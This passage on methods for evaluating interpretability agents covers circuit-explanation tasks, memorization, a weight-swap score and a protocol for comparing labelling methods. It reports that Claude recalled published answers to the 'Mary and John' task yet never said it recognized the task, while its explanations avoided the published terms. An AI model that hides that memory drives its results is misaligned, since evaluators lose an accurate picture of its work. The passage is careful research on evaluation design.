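The researchers took six tasks for which earlier papers had identified the relevant components of a language model and described what each one does. In one task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent could see which words a head attended to, project its output onto the vocabulary, and replace its output with its output on another prompt. The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions.

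For comparison, the same language model wrote explanations in a single pass from fixed results on ten prompts and could not run further experiments. The agent did no better than this baseline overall, and neither consistently reproduced the experts' descriptions.

The published answers were sometimes wrong or incomplete. One paper described head 2.6 of a small model as attending to the previous token, but on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. An agent that correctly rejected the published description would have lost points.

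Claude had also memorized some answers. When the researchers asked it about the "Mary and John" task without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads involved and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, recalled some of this too. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned that it recognized the task, and most of its explanations avoided the published terms, so a reader of the transcripts could easily have missed the problem.

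To see how much the systems relied on memory, the researchers mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled versions of them. Scores hardly fell until the shuffled numbers made up more than 70 percent of the mixture, then fell sharply, so the systems did use the evidence. Below that level, scores may have stayed nearly constant because the systems relied on memory or because patterns in the real results were still visible.

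Scoring a system by matching its final answers also leaves out how it reached them. The agent wrote new prompts to test whether its explanations held beyond the original examples, which the baseline couldn't do, but this testing didn't count toward the score.

The researchers then tried a score that needs no published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They used the size of that change to check, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether the heads a system had grouped together were alike. Across five tasks, the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21 and random groups between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent averaged −0.13 to 0.07 and the baseline −0.09 to 0.02, so this score did not separate the agent from the baseline either.

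Anyone can score an input explanation of a single unit without published answers, by measuring the unit's activation. Memorization can still distort a comparison of methods, because Neuronpedia's labels are public and a newer explainer model may have been trained on them.

### A protocol for comparing the two approaches

These problems suggest the following procedure for comparing exemplar labelling with active testing.

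1. Choose the units at random before anyone writes a label, and give every method the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that scores based on explanations mix the quality of the explanation and its scoring with how interpretable the unit is. Using the same units removes this difference between methods. Features from a newly trained SAE also have no public labels to memorize. The number of units matters as well. If the difference in F1 between two methods has a standard deviation of 0.3 across units, the standard error of the average difference is 0.09 with ten units and 0.03 with 100.

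2. Use the same explainer model and the same starting exemplars for every method. Otherwise, a better language model could account for the result.

3. State a budget for each unit, in explainer tokens and in inputs run through the model, and count failed runs. Include a version of exemplar labelling that spends the agent's whole budget on more exemplars, near misses and candidate labels. If the agent beats only the cheap version, the extra computation may have made the difference, and not the new inputs.

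4. Fix the labels, then draw natural inputs from text that no method has used. A random sample of 50 activating excerpts, taken from the whole activation range, gives an estimate of recall. A random sample of 50 excerpts that fit the label gives an estimate of precision. Repeat both on a second corpus, because the first may contain few of the inputs that separate the labels.

5. Have a person or model that took no part in the labelling write the synthesized inputs. This writer sees the competing labels in random order, without knowing where they came from, and writes inputs on which they disagree. For "clock times" and "digits on either side of a colon", these could include "half past seven" and "John 3:16". On each such input, the activation shows which label was right.

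6. Have a separate judge decide whether each input fits each label, without seeing the activations or the prompt that produced the input. People should check a sample of these decisions. Set the activation threshold before looking at any results.

7. Report precision, recall and either F1 or correlation for the natural inputs, and give the results on synthesized inputs separately. Score some labels from unrelated units in the same way as a baseline. If an agent wins on the synthesized inputs but ties on the natural ones, it has found distinctions that seldom arise in the corpus. Those matter to an auditor who expects unusual inputs, and much less to someone searching ordinary text.
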